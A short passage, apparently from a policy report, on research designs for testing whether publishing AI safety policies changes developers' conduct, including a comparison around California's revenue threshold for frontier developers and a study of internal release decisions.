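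Companies that publish policies voluntarily also differ from those that don't. If they caused less harm per user, the reason might be that cautious managers both write policies and test their products well. To tell whether publishing itself made the difference, researchers would need to compare similar companies with and without a duty to publish, and none of the studies here makes that comparison.

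Researchers could start with California's law to study whether publication changes conduct. Its full publication duty applies only to frontier developers above a revenue threshold, so they could compare companies just above and just below it, before and after the law took effect. But only a handful of developers anywhere train models large enough to be covered, so a single bad incident at one of them could reverse the result. Several had also published safety frameworks years before the law required it.

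Researchers could study release decisions more easily than disasters. They could ask each company to list every release it considered in a year, along with the test results, the policy in force and what managers decided. If companies with published limits held back more models that failed their tests than companies with private limits, that would be evidence that publication changes conduct. Most of these records are internal, so the study would depend on regulators, or on evaluators with the kind of access METR had.
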